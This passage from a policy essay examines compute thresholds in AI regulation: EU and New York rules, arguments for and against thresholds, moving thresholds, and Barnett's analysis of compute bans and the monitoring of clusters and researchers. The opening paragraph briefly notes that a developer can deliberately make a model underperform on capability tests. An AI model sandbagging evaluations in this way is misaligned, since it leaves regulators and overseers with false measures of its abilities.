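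Other regulators use simple filters in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform with 44 million may do more harm than one above the threshold. A filter has to be cheap and available early. A developer can estimate training compute before it begins a run, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. Capability tests come later and cost more, and a developer can deliberately make a model underperform on them.

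Using a compute threshold as a first filter, with later tests to correct its mistakes, is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models. A provider in the EU can contest the classification, and New York's duties for smaller developers amount to little more than publishing a report. The approach is less convincing when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because that model may never be tested.

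Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training compute is now outdated. They made it because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and no more than about 14% in nearly all the cases they knew of. They also doubted that post-training could lift a model past others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Within months, reasoning training had begun to change both post-training's share of compute and how much it could improve a model. New York and the EU include post-training in their counts.

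Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by arguing that frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That was a good description of models up to GPT-4. But GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and McCandlish's statement suggests that Anthropic's recent models have also advanced without record-breaking training runs. Training compute still distinguishes the leading companies' models from the great majority, but it is no longer a reliable way to rank the top models.

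A regulator can compensate by setting the threshold lower. Moving it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP allows for a tenfold gain from better methods or longer reasoning, but in the forecast for 2028 it only about doubles the number of models covered, from 81 to 165. That tradeoff seems reasonable if covered models face only light duties at first.

Heim and Koessler also expected regulators to keep revising the threshold, and suggested that it could move automatically. One option is to set it an order of magnitude below the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Hooker proposed a similar threshold, set at a percentile of each year's models, but she would combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

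Whether a moving threshold helps depends on the risk. A government that wants early notice of abilities nobody has seen before should watch the frontier, and a threshold that rises with the largest training run lets it do so. Such a threshold works poorly for a known ability, such as expert help in making a biological weapon. In the table's example, after five years a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while the known ability would need only 4 × 10²³ FLOP even at the slower rate of progress. To catch that ability, the threshold has to fall every year, until too many people can reach it for anyone to enforce it.

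### Limiting compute over the long run

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines that endpoint in *The Closing Window* (August 2026). The paper concerns a much stronger measure than a duty to report, under which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, and verify one another's compliance.

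The plan targets training because controlling a finished model is far harder. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few, and the best open models fit in about a terabyte of storage. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted.

Such a ban works only while dangerous models need large clusters and any model below the limit is safe. Efficiency gains undermine both conditions. Suppose governments leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of 16 running for a year at 40% utilisation performs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, that requirement would fall to 2 × 10²³ FLOP in less than six years if efficiency triples every year, and in under three years if it improves tenfold every year. At sixtyfold, the top of the range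 that Barnett cites, the fall would take about a year and a half.

Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but each reduction in size would make the monitoring more intrusive, and it would be hopeless if a single consumer graphics card were enough. Developers could get round the limit sooner through distributed training, which links many small clusters over the internet. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because researchers would still know the published methods.

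Barnett concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict some research into better methods if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Such restrictions would go far beyond any law discussed above and would lose the main advantage of governing compute, which is that chips are easier to control than ideas. He thinks they would be somewhat easier to enforce because few researchers can advance the frontier, perhaps through regular interviews about their work. Monitoring researchers would no longer be enough once AI systems could do the research themselves, because governments would then also have to control what people do with models they already have.
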